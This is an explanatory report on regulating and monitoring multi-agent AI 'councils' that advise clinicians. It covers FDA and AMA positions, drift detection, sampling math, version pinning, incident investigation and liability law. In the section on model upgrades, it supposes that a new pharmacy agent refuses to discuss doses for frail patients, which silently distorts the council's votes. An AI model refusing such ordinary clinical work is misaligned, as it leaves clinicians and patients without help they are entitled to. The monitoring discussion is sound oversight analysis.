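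The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency" because it could suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, wants devices tested on specific tasks, such as gathering information, identifying treatments and recognising when to escalate. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment provides enough evidence.

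The Chamber is right that a pass on a broad exam would encourage hospitals to use a council for tasks nobody tested. But separate tests of each task don't show how often a council completes a series of tasks without error. If a council performs five tasks in a row and gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right in only 0.95^5, or about 77%, of cases. Regulators would therefore need tests of the whole series as well as of each task.

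The Chamber also wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the evaluation standards. Developers know best how their products fail, and a standard written without them could easily test the wrong things. They should be able to propose methods, but because they profit from an easy test, there is good reason to leave the sequestered cases and the grading to others.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is true of the model, the prompts and the discussion between agents, which a hospital can hardly test in depth, but the argument is weaker for the data going in. A developer can't tell from its own test charts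 how often a particular hospital's medication list leaves out what patients buy at the supermarket, so each hospital would still need a shadow run on its own patients before its doctors see any advice.

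## Monitoring, model updates and responsibility after deployment

A shadow run tests the council and the hospital as they are at the time, and both soon change. The hospital may buy new records software, cardiologists may revise a guideline, and the developer may replace the underlying model. Someone therefore has to keep checking the council as long as doctors use it.

### Watching a council at work

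The simplest check is to run the same test cases through the council every week and after every change. Since the cases stay the same, any difference in the answers comes from the council or from chance. In some cases, the correct answer should depend on a single line in a nurse's note. This check can't detect a change in the patients, and its answer key goes out of date when a guideline changes.

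Clinicians can also review a sample of real outputs and notice problems that the tests don't cover. Their time is expensive, so the sample is usually small.

Drift detection compares statistics from recent cases with those from earlier ones. Software can do this for every case because nobody has to judge whether an output was harmful. Suppose the agents' first answers usually differ in 12% of the council's 1,400 cases a week. Chance alone would rarely push the weekly figure below 9.4% or above 14.6%. If it drops to 8% after an update, something has changed, though the figure can't show whether the agents have improved or now share the same mistakes. Doctors' behaviour can drift too. If they overrule the council less often each month, the council may be improving or the doctors may have stopped checking its answers.

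Monitoring for drift won't detect a fault that has been present since the first day, because it causes no drift. If the intake software has always left out admission notes, the data look the same every week, and patients keep going home carrying ibuprofen.

Another model can supervise the council by reading each discussion and holding back a doubtful recommendation until a clinician has seen it. The auditor agent in MedAgentAudit raised many false alarms, so a similar supervisor would also create work for clinicians. It is better for the vendor to update the supervisor and the council at different times, because if both change on the same day, nobody can tell which of them caused a change in the number of alarms.

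In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to monitor AI-enabled medical devices. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the topics, which include performance metrics, data sources and "triggers for reassessment". A hospital should write down its triggers before it starts using the council, because after a year of use many people will have reasons to explain away a bad result.

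### How much a 2% sample misses

Suppose the council issues 200 recommendations a day and clinicians review a random 2% of them. Over 50 days, the council issues 10,000 recommendations and clinicians review 200, which takes 20 hours at six minutes each. If 1% of the council's recommendations are harmful, there will be about 100 harmful ones, and the reviewers will find about two. If the rate doubles to 2%, there will be about 200, and the reviewers will find about four.

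An average of two harmful recommendations per sample is hard to distinguish from an average of four. At the old rate, about one sample in seven will contain four or more by chance. At the new rate, nearly a quarter of samples will contain two or fewer. If the hospital raises an alarm at five, about 5% of samples at the old rate will trigger a false alarm, and 63% of samples at the new rate will miss the doubling. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful recommendation they read.

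With 1,000 reviews and an alarm threshold of 16, false alarms stay at about 5% and the hospital detects the doubling about 84% of the time. The reviews take 100 clinician hours over the 50 days, or two hours a day.

Pooling results from many hospitals makes the alarm come sooner, but after the same number of harmful recommendations. One hospital that reviews 2% of its cases takes 250 days to collect 1,000 reviews, and 100 such hospitals take two and a half days. Either way, the council issues 50,000 recommendations in that time, about 500 more of them harmful than at the old rate. Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only one hospital.

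A random sample includes very few patients from small groups. If one patient a day has recently bled on a blood thinner, there are 50 such patients among the 10,000, and a 2% sample contains one on average. Reviewing all 50 would take only five hours, so the hospital should set each group's sampling rate by how much harm a mistake could do.

An auditor agent can help reviewers find more harmful recommendations in the same number of reviews. Suppose it flags half of all harmful recommendations, along with 400 sound ones. At the old rate of harmful recommendations, it flags 450 in total, and reviewers who check 200 of those find about 22 harmful ones. After the rate doubles, it flags 500, and reviewers who check 200 find about 40. A rise from 22 to 40 is much easier to notice than a rise from two to four. The hospital still needs a random sample to find harmful recommendations the auditor misses.

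Some physicians want every case reviewed, not just a sample. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April calls for regular meetings to review the outcomes, including delayed consequences, of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. For this council, that would mean returning to 20 hours of review a day. But delayed consequences do need to be reviewed, because someone who reads only the recommendation can't know that the patient had a stroke three weeks later. Software could search for readmissions and deaths among all the council's patients and refer those cases to the meeting.

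### Whether monitoring can replace earlier evidence

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Covington (2026) takes this as a sign that the agency may be open to delaying some checks until after approval. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) also lists the question among its main points. The FDA's press release (2026) refers to "risk-proportionate" monitoring, which suggests that riskier devices would need more of it.

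The case for the trade is that no affordable trial can find rare harms. If a premarket test of 3,000 cases finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Use in 100 hospitals would produce 20,000 cases in a day. Some faults also appear only when tired staff use the council with messy charts. If the council prevents errors, patients go without that protection during each year of further testing.

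The argument against deploying a council on early evidence is that patients bear the uncertainty, often without knowing, and that the monitoring may turn out weaker than promised. Under accelerated approval in the US, companies can sell some drugs on early evidence if they agree to run a confirmatory trial, and a number of those trials ran years late. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that such a trial be under way before approval. The equivalent for a council would be to have the reviewers hired, the data flowing and the stopping rule written before the first patient.

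Using monitoring in place of a trial makes most sense when monitoring would reveal a harm quickly and someone could undo it. An unnecessary blood count, for example, appears in the laboratory's log the same day. A stroke after a late restart of apixaban would be hard to trace to the council through monitoring alone, because atrial fibrillation often causes strokes anyway and the patient may be in another hospital by then. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for a trial when the council advises on restart dates.

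A hospital can also reduce the uncertainty by giving the council less authority at first. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of authority. A system can provide information (A0), give advice (A1), prepare an action that a clinician confirms (A2), act within set limits without approval of each case (A3), or manage care adaptively (A4). Unlike the four levels of Ye and colleagues, this scale covers systems that act without a signature. Each level applies to one task and action in one workflow, so the same council could be at A3 for blood counts and A1 for apixaban.

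Liu and Liu pair the scale with two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the system may do and under which conditions. An "autonomy safety case" links that permission to evidence from the particular deployment and to the remaining risks. If the conditions are no longer met, the hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. If the laboratory feed became unreliable, for example, the council might go back to drafting blood-count orders for a doctor to confirm. Liu and Liu present this as a proposal and want independent tests of whether people classify systems consistently, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects care. They also regard greater autonomy as optional, so a council could stay at A1 permanently.

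### When one member gets a new model

In a council, upgrading one agent affects the others because they read what it writes. A new pharmacy model might be more accurate but also write more confidently, so that the other agents defer to it more often. Hall Render notes that a third-party model can influence when a device refuses, what content it allows and how it formats its output. If the new pharmacy model refuses to discuss doses for frail patients, the chair may count two votes out of two and report a unanimous decision. If the new model writes "7 days" where the old one wrote "day 7", the software that counts votes may discard its answer.

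Upgrading one agent can make the council less accurate. Suppose three agents run on models from different developers and make errors independently. One is right 85% of the time and the other two are right 80% of the time, so a majority vote is right 91.2% of the time. The vendor then replaces one of the weaker models with the model that the strongest agent uses, and these two agents now always make the same errors. The upgraded agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but the council's falls to 85% because the two matching agents always vote together and decide every case. Testing the upgraded agent alone would not reveal this drop.

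Version pinning prevents such surprises. The vendor fixes the exact release of every model, along with the prompts, tools, settings and guideline library, and gives the combination one version number. Nothing changes until the vendor issues a new version. If each of the five agents could run on either of two releases, there would be 32 combinations, and the vendor would have properly tested only a few.

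However, a pinned council's guidelines go out of date, its security flaws stay unpatched, and model developers withdraw old releases. The council therefore still has to be updated, but pinning lets the vendor control when to do so.

Before switching, the vendor can run the old and new versions on the same stored charts, but it should first run the old version twice to measure how much its answers vary without an update. If the old council gives a different restart date on 6% of charts when rerun, and the new council differs from the old on 15%, most of the differences come from the update. Clinicians should read the charts on which the versions differ before the new version is used in any patient's care. The hospital can then run the new version in shadow mode, where its output doesn't affect care, before introducing it on one ward. It can keep the old version ready in case it has to switch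 back.

### Change control plans

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new application. US law allows the FDA to agree to a change control plan in advance, so that specified updates don't need a new application. The plan describes the changes, sets out the methods for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

For the bleeding patient's council, the plan might allow the vendor to replace the pharmacy agent's model with a later release from the same developer, with the same tools and permissions. The whole council would have to repeat the tests, because agents can share errors. It might have to identify every drug that raises the risk of bleeding on at least 98 of 100 test charts, and then complete two weeks in shadow mode. If it failed, the vendor would keep the old release. The plan couldn't allow the pharmacy agent to start ordering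 drugs, because that would change the council's intended use.

UpDoc's plan was easier to write because every permitted change had to leave the fixed dosing logic alone. A council has no such fixed part, and nobody can describe in advance how a future model will differ from the current one. The plan therefore has to rely on tests, which find only the faults their designers thought of. For that reason, a sensible plan would cover only small changes and require a new FDA review for a change of developer or a new model for all five agents.

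The AMA wants the AI tools that insurers use to review care to be audited every year and whenever there are significant changes to models, training data or clinical guidelines. The same triggers would suit a council. For example, a new guideline on restarting blood thinners can make a previously correct answer wrong even if the software hasn't changed.

### What a master file would and wouldn't do

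Council vendors often know little about the models they buy. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a partial solution, the Foundation Model Device Master File, through which a developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about a general-purpose model. According to HLTH (2026), the file could cover training methods, known limitations, safety measures and health-specific evaluations. A device manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application, and one file could support many products.

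The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each manufacturer would still have to show independently that its device was safe and effective. A council with models from four developers would need four files, as well as evidence that the models work well together.

The FDA already accepts master files for other devices. It reads the confidential parts, but the manufacturer that relies on the file may never see them. If the new files worked the same way, they would help a reviewer judge the bleeding patient's council but wouldn't help her doctor or hospital. The FDA would also need to know which release a file describes, because a file about last year's model would be of little use for judging its replacement. Since the programme would be voluntary, developers that earn little from medicine might not take part.

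### From a second bleed back to its cause

Suppose the bleeding patient restarts apixaban on day seven, keeps taking ibuprofen, and returns on day twelve with another bleed. This time the emergency doctor asks what she takes for her knees and reports the case.

The hospital should first preserve the evidence by locking the council's record and a copy of what the physician saw on the screen, and by telling the vendor to keep its logs. If the council is a regulated device, reporting deadlines start before anyone knows the cause. In the United States, a hospital has 10 working days to report a serious injury that a device may have contributed to, and the manufacturer usually has 30 days to report it to the FDA. In the EU, the manufacturer has up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, and up to 10 if the patient died.

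Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) argue in *Agentic AI in Healthcare* that hospitals now have to govern the path an agent takes as well as its answer, because an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts. An investigator can follow one fact along that path, in this case the ibuprofen, to find where it dropped out. The entry numbers in the table refer to the invented audit record from earlier.

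| Possible cause | What the record would show | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chart error | Ibuprofen is missing from the chart, or from the part of it that should list her medicines | Ask the patient and the nurse, and compare the documents |
| Intake error | The chart mentions ibuprofen, but the case summary in entry 1 does not | Run intake again on the chart as of 09:02 |
| Agent's error | The summary mentions ibuprofen, but the votes in entries 2–4 ignore it | Rerun each agent several times from its stored input |
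| Bad synthesis | An agent raised ibuprofen, but the chair's draft in entry 6 leaves it out | Compare the agents' messages with the draft |
| Failed clinician review | The screen in entry 9 showed the warning, and the physician accepted the advice anyway | Check the stored screen, the time spent and the order itself |

Several of these can be true at once. In her case, the incomplete medication list was a chart error, and leaving out the nurse's note was an intake error. The agents and the chair worked correctly from the information they had, but the design has a weakness because the verifier relied on the same medication list.

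The investigator should still add ibuprofen to the summary and rerun the agents. If the agents still choose day seven, the council has a second fault, and repairing intake alone wouldn't protect the next patient. Entry 9 shows that the physician accepted the recommendation but placed no order, so the investigator also has to look for the order in the hospital's ordering system. Another doctor may have placed it and discharged the patient without ever seeing the council's advice.

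The most urgent result is a list of other patients whose admission notes were also missing. Entry 1 shows which documents intake left out, so the hospital can search every council record for the same omission and telephone those patients the same day.

The council plainly missed something it should have found, but that fault may not have caused the harm. Suppose 3% of patients like her bleed again if they restart on day seven without ibuprofen, and 5% do if they restart while taking it. Of every five who bleed while taking both, three would have bled without the ibuprofen. The chance that ibuprofen caused her bleed is then 40%, so a court that requires her to show that it more likely than not did so would reject her claim.

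### Manufacturer, hospital and clinician

The table also helps to divide responsibility. The manufacturer designed the intake software, the prompts and the chair's rules, and knows best how they fail. The hospital decides how staff keep the medication list, how many cases each doctor reviews and whether anyone reads the monitoring results. The physician knows the patient, can ask her questions, and decides whether to prescribe. In this case, all three could have prevented the bleed.

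The AMA published two frameworks on these questions in October 2026. The first covers agents that take on clinical functions. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports its central principle, that such agents must be supported by evidence and keep performing well. The framework sets out four questions, which cover what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Continued performance matters as much as evidence, so a council that earned permission to order blood counts with one model should have to earn it again when the model is replaced.

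The second framework concerns liability, and in *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability* the association calls for "clear accountability". *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Under such a clause, a hospital might agree to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, even when the vendor's software is at fault. The vendor then has less reason to fix its intake program. The AMA has an interest here, since it earlier asked the federal government to support limits on physicians' liability for AI errors, but that does not weaken its objection to these clauses.

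A report by the national federation of state medical boards, which license and discipline US doctors, stressed human accountability (FSMB, 2024). Law360 summarised the report as leaving the onus "squarely on doctors", even when the hospital or another employer supplies the AI. That guidance is better suited to a doctor who chooses her own tools than to one whose hospital has built a council into the ordering screen.

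In May 2026, as more states proposed or set up trial schemes like Utah's, the federation formed a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI for the boards (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In December, the federation recommended physician-level standards for AI tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription (Landi, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, 2026). The recommendations are not binding until individual states adopt them. They clearly cover Doctronic's system in Utah. The bleeding patient's council only advises a doctor, so it is further from their main target, and its errors would still reach a board mainly through a complaint about the doctor.

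Patient advocates worry that nobody will be held responsible for errors. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warns that patients may struggle to find out who was responsible and to obtain the records they need, while some vendors protect themselves by contract. Public Citizen objects that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. It wants every diagnosis, prescription and renewal to remain attributable to a licensed clinician. That would give patients someone to hold responsible, but the imbalance between clinicians and companies would remain unless the companies also took on more liability.

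### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

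Under the directive, both the council's manufacturer and the developer of a defective model inside it can be liable. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A hospital that substantially modifies the council outside the manufacturer's control, perhaps by rewriting the agents' prompts, can become liable as a manufacturer. Otherwise, national negligence law governs claims against the hospital and the doctor.

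Patients rarely have the evidence to prove a defect in software, so the directive helps them in stages. If a patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form, so raw logs might not be enough. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, and the patient still has to establish damage and causation.

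The position is less clear when the evidence no longer exists. The disclosure duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer could argue that it can't disclose a log it deleted last year. The patient has two other routes. A court must presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires. This route is weaker before August 2028, when the AI Act's logging duty starts to apply to the council. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that what she alleges is likely.

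The court also presumes causation if the council was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. A second bleed is typical of the harm caused by overlooking ibuprofen, so the patient with a 40% chance of causation could succeed under this presumption unless the manufacturer showed that she would probably have bled anyway. Without a complete record, the manufacturer would have little evidence for that argument.

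The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs looks very short next to the time limits for liability claims under these rules. A patient generally has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the manufacturer's liability usually lasts ten years from when the product went on the market.

If a defect and a doctor's careless review both contributed to the harm, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. A contract cannot take away the patient's rights under the directive, but it can affect who pays in the end, so indemnification clauses matter in Europe too.

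### The doctor who signs

Doctors object that a signature can make them answerable for errors they had no way to detect. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that doctors are seeking legal protection as AI makes it less clear what counts as negligence.

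Research on automation bias supports them, since clinicians in those studies often followed bad advice. If most competent doctors would have missed an error, it seems unfair to call one of them careless for missing it. But courts judge with hindsight, and the nurse's note looks hard to overlook once everyone knows about the ibuprofen.

Shielding physicians from all liability would go too far. The physician is often the only person who can question the patient, and she would probably review the council's advice less carefully if she risked nothing by signing it unread. An injured patient would also have no one to claim compensation from, unless the manufacturer or the hospital became liable instead.

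A fairer test is what the physician could have found out from her screen in the time the hospital gave her. Suppose the dose calculator had used another patient's kidney function and the screen showed only a normal-looking dose. She would have had no reason to doubt it, so the blame should fall on the manufacturer, or on the hospital if its own system mixed up the patients. But she bears some of the responsibility for the ibuprofen, even though the software hid the note, because asking about painkillers after a bleeding ulcer is ordinary practice with or without a council.

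How much responsibility the clinician bears depends partly on her workload. The audit record shows that she accepted the council's recommendation after 40 seconds, which a lawyer could use against her, but it doesn't show how many other cases were waiting. The hospital should keep that day's staffing and caseload figures with the record, so that an investigator can tell whether she had time for a longer review.
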